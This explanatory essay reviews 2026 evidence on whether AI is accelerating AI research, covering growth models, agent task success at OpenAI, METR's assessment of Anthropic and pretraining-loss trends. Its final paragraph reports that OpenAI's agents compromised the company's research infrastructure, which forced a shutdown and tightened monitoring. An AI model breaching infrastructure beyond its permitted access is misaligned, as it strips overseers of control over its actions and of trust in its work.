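Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply. If *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. But at the lower end of that range, software would have to become about a million times as efficient to reach that speed, so the forecast depends on software having a lot of room left to improve.

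Hardware probably won't stay fixed, which makes an explosion easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several parts of the economy at once. Better software can help researchers in other fields, including hardware, and their discoveries help software research. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields led to infinite growth within six years.

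This doesn't conflict with Tadepalli's result. If *r* for software on fixed chips were 0.9, software progress alone would eventually slow down, but it could still contribute to a slower explosion that also involved more and better chips.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is now, Tadepalli asks what happens if automation and efficiency keep improving at recent rates, and Eth and Davidson start from an AI that can already do all the research. The loop could be too weak to accelerate progress in 2026 but become strong enough later. Even if it is strong enough at the start, it could weaken as software approaches its limits.

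They also differ on what has to accelerate. AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where it can check the results automatically, while its other abilities improve slowly for lack of suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. In that case, software efficiency could grow explosively without much effect on the rest of the economy. Two researchers could then look at the same events and disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had happened.

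Each round of improvement takes time, but growth models usually treat feedback as continuous, so that a discovery benefits the next researchers immediately. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of a round falls rapidly towards zero. He concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

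In the toy model's accelerating case, the ninth doubling takes only six days. If the AIs need at least a week to train and test a new version, the model stops being accurate at about that point. Efficiency might then double once a week, which is steady exponential growth. Or the larger workforce might achieve more in each round, with gains of twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold, for a 64-fold improvement in three weeks. That is faster than exponential growth. Efficiency would never become infinite, as it would in a true mathematical explosion, but the difference would hardly matter to people living through it.

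The most damaging disagreements are about the data. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of more than ten, and researchers can't calculate *r* accurately without knowing how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what labs spend running AI to do research. This spending matters more as AI does more of the work, and the labs could easily report it.

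## Is AI already speeding up all parts of AI research?

AI agents now do some of the work in almost every part of AI research, but they are far better at some parts than at others. Their work doesn't necessarily make AI improve faster, because a lab could hand half its work to agents and still release better models at the old pace if, for example, it has to wait for chips. If progress does speed up, it might settle at a higher speed rather than keep accelerating. The evidence from 2026 is strong on how much work agents do, mixed on whether progress has sped up, and thin on whether a speed-up would sustain itself.

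### The work that agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most detailed figures. It estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

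Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work: they completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. That code affects how many copies of an AI researcher a fixed number of chips can run, so it is one of the most useful things an AI could improve. Agents have already beaten human engineers on single kernels, where a program can score every attempt, but serving code has to work as part of a much larger system.

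Suppose a person needs four hours for either kind of task and half an hour to check an agent's attempt, and has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. With a 79% success rate, the average task takes the person 1.3 hours, which is about three times as fast as working without the agent. With a 25% success rate, it takes 3.5 hours, which saves only half an hour. Someone who does equal numbers of both gets through the work only 1.65 times as fast and spends almost three-quarters of the time on the tasks that agents are bad at, as Amdahl's law would predict.

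OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, explains how the company makes such estimates. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents fail more often in those uncertain cases, the success rates are too high. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents, or they may have started delegating harder tasks, which would lower it.

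For the September figures, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

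Other figures measure how much the lab puts into agents rather than what it gets out of them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In August, OpenAI's agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, so an agent that spent eight hours on a failed experiment added a full day to the total, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as three days of "research output".

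The amount of code is a similarly loose guide. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to METR's *Notes* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is far less than eightfold because researchers also do things other than write code, and because code tends to be worth less when it is easier to produce. Code quality matters too. In another METR study listed in *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

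Epoch AI tested newer models on tasks from its own research in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Staff graded six models by hand, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

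This fits the low share of planning in OpenAI's data. But Epoch's work is analysis and writing about AI, and a model that writes a mediocre research report might still be very good at improving a training method. The test also measured whole tasks against a professional standard, and a model that does most of a task well can still save a person a lot of time.

### Has progress sped up at Anthropic?

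METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to answer this question for any lab. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

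The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

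METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the extra speed can be divided that way, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the early part of it, in late 2025.

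Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it said this information could help other developers. There is no particular reason to suspect METR of bias, since it took no payment for the work and disclosed that one of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

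The public scores also have other explanations. In a comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each lab's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which weren't good enough then to be much help.

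Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no speedup. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump when it introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump fits the data quite well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast afterwards, but fits poorly if the speed didn't change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump with no acceleration, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

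I think there is a fairly good case that Anthropic's models were improving faster in 2026, but a weaker case that AI was the main reason.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The measurements aren't nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might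 already have crossed the threshold.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She is a researcher at METR who didn't work on the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better software. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth, and training runs keep growing at the old rate. To double the overall growth rate, software has to contribute three times as much as before. If software normally contributes two-thirds of the growth, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

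Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, and each can make up for the other as in the ρ = 0 case of the production function, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guessed that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast by November.

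Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about 12-fold, but this is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Its author has since changed their views, and AI agents have improved.

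The result also depends heavily on the weight given to researchers' labour. Cunningham and colleagues used a weight of one-third, based on labs' spending, and with that weight the same reasoning requires 8 to 27 times as much labour. Speed-ups at the top of that range are hard to reconcile with agents that fail at half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. If the model is roughly right, either Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than it looks or some of it came from something other than faster researchers, such as experiments that need less computation.

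### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the probability rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51.

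In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months to November than in the four years from 2022 through 2025.

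Scaling laws predict the opposite. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove starts at 1 and falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in training compute. The first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.2, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.128. A lab whose compute grows at a steady rate should therefore see its loss fall more and more slowly. To make the loss fall seven times as fast through scale alone, a lab that had been tripling its compute every year would have to increase it more than 2,000-fold in a year. No lab can buy chips that quickly, so better methods, better data or something unusual about the earlier period must explain most of the change.

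The earlier period was unusual because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's models still improved enormously over those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and reasoning. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to this argument, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released at about that time in similar terms.

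On this account, people did most of the research, and the steep fall is a delayed gain that could end once OpenAI has caught up. This seems to me at least as plausible as the idea that AI caused the fall. Both could be true, since agents may have helped to fix the problem.

Measurement may explain some of it too. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Newer models also split text into longer tokens than GPT-4 did. A model that uses 10% fewer tokens for the same text has about 11% higher loss per token, even if it predicts the text equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the first line look too flat.

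Training data is a further complication. Patel and Han avoided using loss on a fixed text in their experiment because the models they compared had learned from different data, as had OpenAI's models. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's will predict that code better, even if it hasn't improved at anything else.

Broader measures of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR published a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its main work. Models may differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most benchmarks let a model reason at length. A new model could therefore be much better at each prediction but gain less from longer reasoning.

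Anthropic has now also released its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore a useful measure of one component. OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but it doesn't show why, and it is only weak evidence of how fast the finished models improved.

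### Google DeepMind's different account

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

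This is the clearest example of AI doing much more of the work without a measurable change in the pace of progress. But the company is reporting on itself, as OpenAI was, and a single index can miss important improvements.

Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, appeared to contradict it. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been talking about newer models than the October report covered, but both statements could be true even of the same models. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate, so AI could be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. An interview is also much weaker evidence than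 a measured trend, and executives have reasons to make their technology sound impressive.

### Is the speed-up feeding itself?

None of these sources shows that AI is already speeding up all parts of AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is an average over about a year. If AI had doubled the pace of progress once and then not raised it further, the average could look much the same as if the pace had risen throughout. Evaluators would need to measure the pace several times to see whether it kept increasing.

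Cotra argues that it probably will. Because ideas get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at double speed. If the help grows faster than that, progress accelerates. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on the disputed assumption that the speed-up will keep compounding.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence against the claim that one slow part of research must hold back the rest, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR also found that, although researchers had seen "signs of life", AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts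 of model training, so people are still essential to AI research.

The stock of chips was growing at all of these labs too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the growth already under way may still have contributed. At OpenAI, experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company noted that its available computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. These figures can't show whether progress would pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if hardware were fixed.

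Safety work can also become the slow part of AI research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. When it restricted its new Astra model further in August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models, but not to the one the company most needed to study. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Faster coding agents won't remove that limit unless people can also trust what the agents do.
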